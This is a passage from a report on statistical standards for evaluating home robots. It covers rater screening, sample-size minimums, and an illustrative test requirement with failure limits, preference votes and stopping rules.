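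Observers first take tests of eyesight and colour vision. After the session, researchers can screen out people whose scores are erratic. A score counts as extreme if it is more than two standard deviations from the panel's average for that picture, or about 4.5 if the scores don't roughly follow a bell curve. Researchers reject an observer if more than 5% of that person's scores are extreme and

$$\left|\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}\right|<0.3$$

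where $P$ is the number of extremely high scores and $Q$ is the number of extremely low ones. An observer with six high and four low extremes gets 0.2 and is out. One with nine low and one high gets 0.8 and stays, because that person may simply be strict. The rule is meant for small panels of non-experts, and researchers should apply it only once.

This is a better model for preference tests than removing everyone who disagrees with the majority, because it targets inconsistent raters and tends to keep people with a stable minority view. But it would need changes for comparisons, since a choice between two outputs has no extreme scores. Repeating some pairs would find inconsistent raters more directly.

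The minimum of 15 observers can't simply carry over either. If 15 people each compare two robots once, the result is statistically significant only if at least 12 choose the same one. Fifteen observers can be enough for picture quality because each person scores many pictures under controlled conditions, and the aim is to estimate an average opinion. BT.500 also says the number needed depends on the sensitivity of the method and the size of the difference researchers hope to find.

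### Should AI standards set a minimum?

A fixed minimum is easy to enforce. An auditor can count raters and trials without assessing a statistical argument, and a developer can't improve the odds of a clean record by testing less. Developers would also have to publish the number of trials, which Abuelsamen found missing from many papers on robot hands.

However, no single number suits every claim. A thousand independent judgements are more than enough to detect a 60% win rate, but showing that failures occur less than once in 1,000 uses takes more than 1,000 trials without a failure. The number of judgements also doesn't show how many people gave them, since 20 people could supply all 1,000. Once a number appears in a standard, developers have little reason to exceed it, and buyers may take "meets the standard" to mean "safe". A high minimum would also be a heavy burden on a small company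 whose product can do little harm.

A standard could instead fix the strength of the evidence by setting the largest acceptable failure rate and the required confidence, which together determine the number of trials. This deals with most of the objections, but only if developers can't choose the failure rate. Otherwise, a developer could claim a failure rate below 20%, which takes just 14 trials without a failure. Regulators or industry bodies would have to set limits for each use, a decision that prEN 18228 leaves to providers.

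A fixed minimum makes more sense for raters than for trials. The number of trials needed varies widely with the failure rate, but any claim about what people in general prefer needs a reasonably large and varied group of raters. A standard could, for example, require at least 100 raters for such claims and let the evaluator calculate whether a particular comparison needs more.

### A specimen requirement for a home robot

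The requirement below is an illustration, not a quotation from any standard. It concerns a developer who wants to replace the current policy of a robot that tidies rooms and fetches objects.

| Part | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|
| Failure claim | On at least 95% of days, the robot completes 20 household tasks without dropping, spilling or breaking anything, with 95% confidence |
| Preference claim | People prefer the new policy's behaviour to the old one's, at the 5% significance level |
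| Situations | 153 homes, chosen at random from households like those of expected buyers, with one day of testing in each |
| Pass mark for failures | No more than three homes with a failure, and no injuries |
| Raters | 306 people with no connection to the developer, two for each home |
| Agreement | Raw and chance-corrected agreement, each with a 95% interval |
| Stopping rule | Stop at the fourth home with a failure or at any injury, and never add homes |
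| Updates | A new trial in different homes whenever the policy changes |

The trial counts days instead of tasks because one slippery floor could cause several failures on the same day. Using a different home each day makes the result apply to homes in general. The developer has to list the conditions the homes include, such as stairs, pets, poor lighting and clutter. The claim covers only those conditions, because a small change in conditions can sharply lower a success rate, as the RoboLab tests showed.

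With three failures allowed, a robot that has a bad day 5% of the time has just under a 5% chance of passing, while one that has a bad day 1% of the time has a 93% chance. The developer could make the same claim after 59 homes without a failure, but the better robot would have only a 55% chance of passing that test. The full trial has 3,060 tasks, which ten robots could complete in about 16 days.

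Even so, it is far too small to show that the robot is safe around people. If nobody is hurt in 153 days, the true rate could still be as high as about one injury every seven weeks. The developer would need separate evidence about injuries, such as tests of speed and force limits, and stress tests in which a person or dummy gets in the robot's way.

To test the preference claim, the old policy repeats one randomly chosen task in each home. Two raters watch recordings of both policies in random order, without knowing which is which. Each rater picks the better one and says whether the new policy's behaviour would be acceptable in their own home.

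Suppose the two raters agree in 112 of the 153 homes. The evaluator would report agreement of 73%, with an interval of 66% to 80%, and chance-corrected agreement of 0.46, with an interval of 0.31 to 0.59. Because raters who watch the same recordings tend to make the same choice, the 306 votes carry about as much information as 210 independent votes. That is enough to detect a true win rate of 60%, which requires about 190 independent votes. The new policy would need at least 174 of the 306 votes for a statistically significant lead.

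The average of these votes could hide a problem that affects a minority of buyers, such as wheelchair users or people with poor eyesight. If the robot is meant for such a group, the evaluator should recruit enough of its members to report their preferences separately.

The stopping rule prevents a developer from extending an unsuccessful trial until the results look better. Stopping at the fourth failure is fair because the robot can no longer pass. The evaluator counts the preference votes once, at the end. A developer could still get around the rule by repeating the trial. A robot with a 5% chance of passing each trial would have about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten, so the developer must publish every attempt and change the robot before trying again.

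Updates require the most testing. A developer who changes the policy every month would need 1,836 days of testing a year. The draft of EN 18286 suggests a way to reduce this by defining expected changes in advance, along with the tests and limits that each must meet. A change to the robot's phone app might then need no home trials. For a new policy, the developer could choose the 59-home plan before testing starts and accept the greater risk of failing a good robot. Bundling several changes into one update would reduce testing further, but an urgent safety fix shouldn't have to wait. The developer could release such a fix after a shorter test, with the robot limited to slower movements until the full trial is complete.
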